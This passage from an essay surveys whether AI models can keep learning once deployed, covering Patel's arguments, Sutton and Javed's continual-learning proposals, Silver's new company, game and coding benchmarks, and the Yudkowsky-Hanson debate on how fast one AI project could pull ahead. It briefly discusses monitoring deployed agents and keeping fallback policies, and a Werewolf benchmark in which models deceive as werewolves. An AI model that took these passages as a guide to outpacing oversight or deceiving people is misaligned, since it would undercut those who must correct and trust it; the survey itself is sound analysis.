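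Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't necessarily safe either, because it can fail as the world changes. They recommend that developers keep testing after deployment, monitor the agent for unusual behaviour and have a fallback policy ready. Frozen models therefore aren't always safer, but they have the advantage that a fault found in one copy exists in all of them, and developers can reproduce it.

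Adapters would make a fallback fairly simple. The original weights stay unchanged, so an operator can remove the adapter and return to the model the developer tested. But somebody would first have to notice that something was wrong, and the agent would lose everything it had learned through the adapter, including the useful parts.

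## Whether the remaining gap is a matter of engineering

No developer has shown that a deployed model can retain in its weights what it learns on one job. Some researchers think this isn't necessary. If practice on enough checkable tasks makes a model good at almost everything, including learning within a session, the remaining gap is a matter of engineering, because developers only need to build more environments. Otherwise, researchers have to find a method for learning from the few, slow and ambiguous results that most work provides.

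### The bet on checkable tasks

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues against the laboratories' bet that habits a model learns in software will carry over to work it has never practised. Developers train the model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, where it has to plan, notice its mistakes and keep going after setbacks to succeed. The laboratories expect these habits to carry over because they are useful in any job.

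On this view, it hardly matters that training is inefficient. Patel estimates that models in training need about a million times as many examples as a person does, but a developer pays for training only once. If training costs $1 billion and the model then serves 10 billion sessions, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each. Users care about how quickly the model learns within a session, and that has improved with more reinforcement learning. Supporters of the bet add that many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing disappeared when developers trained larger models.

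A model can become good at a job because its developers built practice environments for that job, or because skills from other environments carried over. High scores alone are not enough to tell which happened. The bet depends on carry-over, since nobody can build an environment for every job.

### Work that nobody can repeat

Patel replies that much of the most valuable work, such as building a company, winning a court case or trading at a profit, can't be practised in this way. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun events to find out which decision mattered.

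Even a coding agent can need about 400 attempts to detect the effect of one decision. If each attempt were a company that takes two years to succeed or fail, learning that one lesson would take about 800 years of running companies. Starting all 400 at once would shorten the wait to two years, but they would compete for the same customers. Human founders learn something from one or two companies, and Patel concludes that models will need to learn with similar efficiency.

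Patel asks whether a model trained only on checkable tasks could have entered Texas politics in 1948 and given better advice on winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson, who won it. He leaves the question open but doubts that it could, partly because training on short tasks doesn't seem to carry over fully to long ones.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had objected that laboratories pay a supply chain of companies for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, while people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

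The essay's best example is a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the model would cover only one small part of one person's job. Nobody would build a new training pipeline for every such part.

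The dilemma is a weaker argument than the example of the biologist. Patel accepts that it is efficient to teach a model common tools once. A model that can learn on the job must also be competent enough to be given the job, and by 2026 Patel was describing training on checkable tasks as the way to reach that competence. AI laboratories could therefore sensibly buy training environments even if they expected models to learn on the job soon. This doesn't answer the example of the biologist, whose skill is specific to one laboratory.

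### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to more of the current approach. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, they argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. They conclude that an agent can hold only a rough approximation of the world and has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in.

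The same argument applies to simulators. Any simulator is a small program that will leave out things like the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. When the interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving companies had trained largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built those simulators and corrected them to match real driving. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. Sutton calls synthetic training data "a big mistake", and Javed adds that a human expert still has to decide which synthetic data is good.

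This is a fair description of how developers build environments today, but the argument rests partly on how much human labour that takes. Models already write many of their own practice tasks. If they also learn to detect where a simulator departs from reality, much of the need for human labour will disappear without the new kind of agent that Sutton and Javed propose.

Javed and Sutton think a method is missing. Javed calls the obstacle to continual learning "absolutely an algorithmic gap", by which he mainly means forgetting. Sutton believes forgetting can be fixed, and proposes two changes. One is for the system to learn a separate step size for each weight. Suppose a new example pushes two weights equally hard, and one of them stores an important old skill. With a shared step size of 0.1, both move by 0.1. With step sizes of 0.001 and 0.1, the important weight moves by only 0.001, while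 the other still moves by 0.1.

The other change, called continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights while the network trains. An ordinary network gets random weights only at the start, and training gradually reduces the variety they provide. OpenAI's surgery on its Dota 2 agent also added randomly initialised units, but researchers chose when and where to do it. Javed thinks developers couldn't apply these algorithms to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else. Nobody has done that at scale yet, so it isn't known whether the method works for language models.

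Sutton also said that no system in the field learns a model of its world and then plans with it. MuZero does, so the claim is too strong. Javed's narrower version is that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself. MuZero predicts the effect of one move at a time, whereas a person planning a trip to another city thinks about catching a flight, not about each step to the airport.

David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, has founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, on a similar view. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was formed in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026, the same month Google DeepMind told staff he was leaving. A person who knew his plans said he wanted to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers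 the foundations of all knowledge".

In 2025, Silver argued that language models are powerful but constrained by human knowledge. Kahn illustrates the point with a move from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Every expert commentating thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to the win. A person rating moves might have penalised it. This objection applies to rewards based on human opinion, but not to those from a proof checker, which accepts a valid proof however strange it looks.

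In NVIDIA's announcement of a partnership with the company, Silver says researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans know. The harder problem, he says, is building systems that discover new knowledge. The two companies are designing hardware and software for agents that act, observe, score and update in tight loops. So even this project, which rejects the current approach, begins with a good deal of engineering.

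Silver and Sutton disagree on some points. NVIDIA expects the new models to learn through simulation as well as experience, but Sutton distrusts simulators that people build. Kahn describes Silver as a purist who thinks AI will need to discard human knowledge. Sutton, however, says that prior knowledge and learning should complement each other, and that a future developer could copy a trained agent and let the copy continue from there.

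### Mathematics and software

Training on checkable tasks has worked best where the checks are exact. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

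Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had one. This is strong evidence that a model that starts from human text can go beyond what humans know. It is also evidence that practice on problems with known answers carries over to one that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. But both the practice and the result were in mathematics, Lean could check every step, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. The proof is therefore little evidence about work that has no checker.

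For software, METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

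A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. If the trend continued, models would be able to do tasks of that length in roughly nine and a half months. That would undercut the view that training on short tasks can't produce long-range skill, although developers are also training models on longer tasks, so the trend reflects both skill carried over from short tasks and direct practice on long ones. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. This matters more for Patel's argument, which gives reason to doubt that kind of progress.

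### Unfamiliar games and weaker checks

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can cope with something new. It consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. At its release in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By autumn, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, then verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

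The difference of almost 30 points came from the setup around the model, so that part of the gap was an engineering problem. Even the lower score shows that a model with frozen weights can work out many unfamiliar rules within a session. The scores don't show whether the model gained this skill by practising on similar environments or carried it over from other training. Such practice is feasible because the environments are small, resettable and easy to score, so developers could build thousands of similar ones for training.

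Performance is less even in strategy games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) estimates how many chips each model wins in each of 50 games of varying complexity. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, but its estimates ranged from +1.95 in one of the simpler games to −0.50 in another. Some of this variation is noise, since the newest models played only one to three opponents in each game.

Werewolf adds conversation and deceit. Eight players talk and vote. Two are secretly werewolves, and the rest are villagers who try to identify them. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 31,500 games between language models on Kaggle, Google's competition site. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best, both as werewolves and as villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their side when they played the seer, a villager who learns other players' roles and has to use this knowledge without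 attracting suspicion. The game has a definite winner, so a developer could train on it. Because all the players were models, the results don't show how well any of them would read or persuade people.

Writing has no comparable score. Mowshowitz says AI is still remarkably bad at writing, in the same newsletter where he celebrates the Riemann proof. This is one reader's judgement, but it is what one would expect if progress depended on being able to check results.

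Running a business combines most of these difficulties. A simulated shop can test whether a model keeps to a plan for a simulated year, and developers can rerun it as often as they like. Because they can rerun it, a good result wouldn't refute Patel, whose argument concerns real customers, competitors and employees. Testing his argument would require models to run real businesses, which would produce results slowly.

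### General models against game programs

Games allow a direct comparison between general models and programs trained on one game. The leaderboard chessbenchllm rates language models by playing them against each other and against chess programs of known strength. In November 2026, its highest-rated general model was Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2,243 on the scale of the chess site Lichess. That corresponds to about 2,130 on the international scale, the level of a strong club player. GPT-6 Astra was at 1,996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,867.

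According to Chessdom, Stockfish has passed 3,700. Ratings from separate pools of players are only roughly comparable, but a gap of 1,500 points would be enormous. The standard formula for the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the gap. At d = 1,500, the weaker player would score about one point in 5,600 games.

The leaderboard's ratings are imprecise. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games at its best setting, and its true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 2,038 to 2,449. A second illegal move forfeits the game, so the ratings also reflect how well a model keeps track of the board. chessbenchllm's developer expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding systematic weaknesses.

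Chess skill has not risen steadily with general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that doesn't reason before answering, is rated 1,643, above GPT-5.6 Sol's best of 1,587. GPT-5.4 reached 1,148 at high effort, while its successor GPT-5.5 scored between 378 and 523 across four effort settings. A program that moves at random is rated 400. Such a fall between successive versions would be surprising if training on checkable tasks reliably improved strategic thinking in general. More likely, chess ability depends heavily on how much chess a model's training included.

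Still, the best models have improved. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated that o3, the strongest model it tested, peaked at about 758 Elo against a chess program, only slightly above an average player. On the leaderboard, which uses a different scale, o3 is 900 points below Gemini 4 Carbon.

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had general models play 5,000 hands of poker each against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program that learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play. Every model lost. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per 100 hands. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 136. For comparison, a player who folds at every opportunity loses about 65, and strong professionals typically win about 5 against their usual opponents.

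Some of GPT-5.3's errors were surprisingly basic. It misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if their suits matched. It also played too predictably. A good player sometimes raises with weak cards so that a raise doesn't reveal a strong hand, but GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best cards.

The losses may understate this last weakness, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents and so doesn't punish predictable play as much as it could. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every game to one who notices the pattern.

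The table compares these results with those of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, who had each pair of models play 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of poker against each other. To reduce luck, they dealt every set of cards twice with the seats swapped. Poker results are in big blinds per 100 hands, and chess ratings are relative to the lowest-rated model, which is set to 0.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker against other models | Poker against GTO Wizard AI |
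|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 | — |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 | — |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | — |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | — |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | — |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | — |

The models' chess rankings were almost unrelated to their poker rankings. The correlation between the two was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but a strong general strategic skill should have produced a closer match. The choice of opponent also affects how strong a model appears. Grok 4 finished third in poker against other models, largely by winning heavily against weak ones such as GPT-5 mini, but against GTO Wizard AI it did barely better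 than if it had folded every hand.

In Go, the comparison suggests a difference in how models search. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on life-and-death problems, where the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. On easy problems, Kimi K2.5 picked the right move 52.0% of the time when given four options, but 27.8% when it had to find the move itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.0% on easy problems with a list of options to 19.0% on the hardest problems without one.

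Bai and colleagues also turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves it considered. Their efficiency score is higher when a model considers the correct move early and spends little effort on wrong ones. Most models behaved more like a search with no network to guide it than like KataGo, the self-play program. Longer reasoning didn't necessarily mean better search. Comparisons involving closed models are rougher because Bai and colleagues could see only summaries of those models' reasoning.

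Kelly (2026) writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that language models playing chess, unlike Stockfish, use pattern recognition to narrow their options, as people do. That is accurate, but people who have studied a game also search possible moves well, and evidence from Go suggests that most models don't.

### What happens when a model trains on the game

Developers could probably close much of this gap if they wanted to. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama language model on chess and estimated its strength at 2,630 Elo, above most human grandmasters. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) trained language models called LoGos to play Go. These models chose good moves about 88% of the time on a test, compared with 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also kept their general abilities, matching or beating comparable open models on other tasks.

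A general model can also get help from outside its weights. *PokerSkill* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and two Claude models a library of written poker advice, retrieves the relevant parts for each decision, and concludes that language models can play at expert level without further training. Language models have had less success designing programs that play Go. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), such programs scored between 0.1% and 15% against KataGo on a 13×13 board.

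Meanwhile, self-play continues to succeed in new games. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the program Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws. Stratego players can't see what their opponent's pieces are, so the program uses a second network to guess them before it searches. It trained on 163 million games against itself.

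The gap in games is therefore an engineering gap, since training a model on the game in question is known to close it. The need to train on each game supports the laboratories' confidence that they can master any field for which they can build an environment, but it weakens the claim that mastery of some fields brings mastery of the rest. Developers also have little commercial reason to perfect a model's chess when it could run Stockfish, but no equivalent program exists for the biologist's slides.

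### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of progress

How quickly AI could overtake people in general ability depends partly on this question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing in 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected very fast gains from a few insights about how to design a mind. Hanson expected broad ability to require much accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which companies across the economy would build gradually.

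In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program was simpler than its predecessor, did without centuries of human knowledge about Go, and became superhuman after three days of self-play. The need for human knowledge, a supposed barrier to fast progress, had not been a barrier here. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but suggested that his opponents would now have to argue that the wider world contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that thinks far faster than people, and that an AI couldn't quickly absorb what people had already learned.

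Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science has long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He argued that most real problems still require complicated combinations of such tools, and that the details matter more than any one tool. AlphaGo Zero was another good tool, but finding one more was little evidence of how many a general AI would need.

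Yudkowsky has been right about some important things. Pretraining lets a model absorb an enormous amount of written human knowledge within months, which removed that part of the barrier. Reinforcement learning, which had produced superhuman results in Go, then produced them in mathematics, using general networks rather than a separate one for each field. Hanson's picture of many specialised parts fits those networks poorly.

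In other ways, events have gone more as Hanson expected. Nine years passed between AlphaGo Zero and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In other fields, people had to build the conditions of a game from proof checkers, test suites and thousands of sandboxes, and many companies now sell these pieces. Developers also started with human knowledge when training language models, instead of discarding it. No single project has left the others behind, and Patel observed in December 2025 that the three leading developers kept overtaking one another, with others close behind.

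Their remaining disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down and no simulator contains. If models can build accurate practice environments for most kinds of work, progress in that work could be as fast as it has been in mathematics, because it would be limited by computation. If they have to learn from real customers and courts, they will have to wait for responses, and faster computation won't shorten that wait.

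Copies could make up for some of that delay by working in thousands of places at once and pooling what they learn. Patel expects this to become the main source of improvement, but with diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a lot, while the millionth might learn almost nothing new. In the same essay, Patel guessed that learning on the job would take another five to ten years to reach human level, and that competitors would copy each partial advance before its inventor could gain a large lead.
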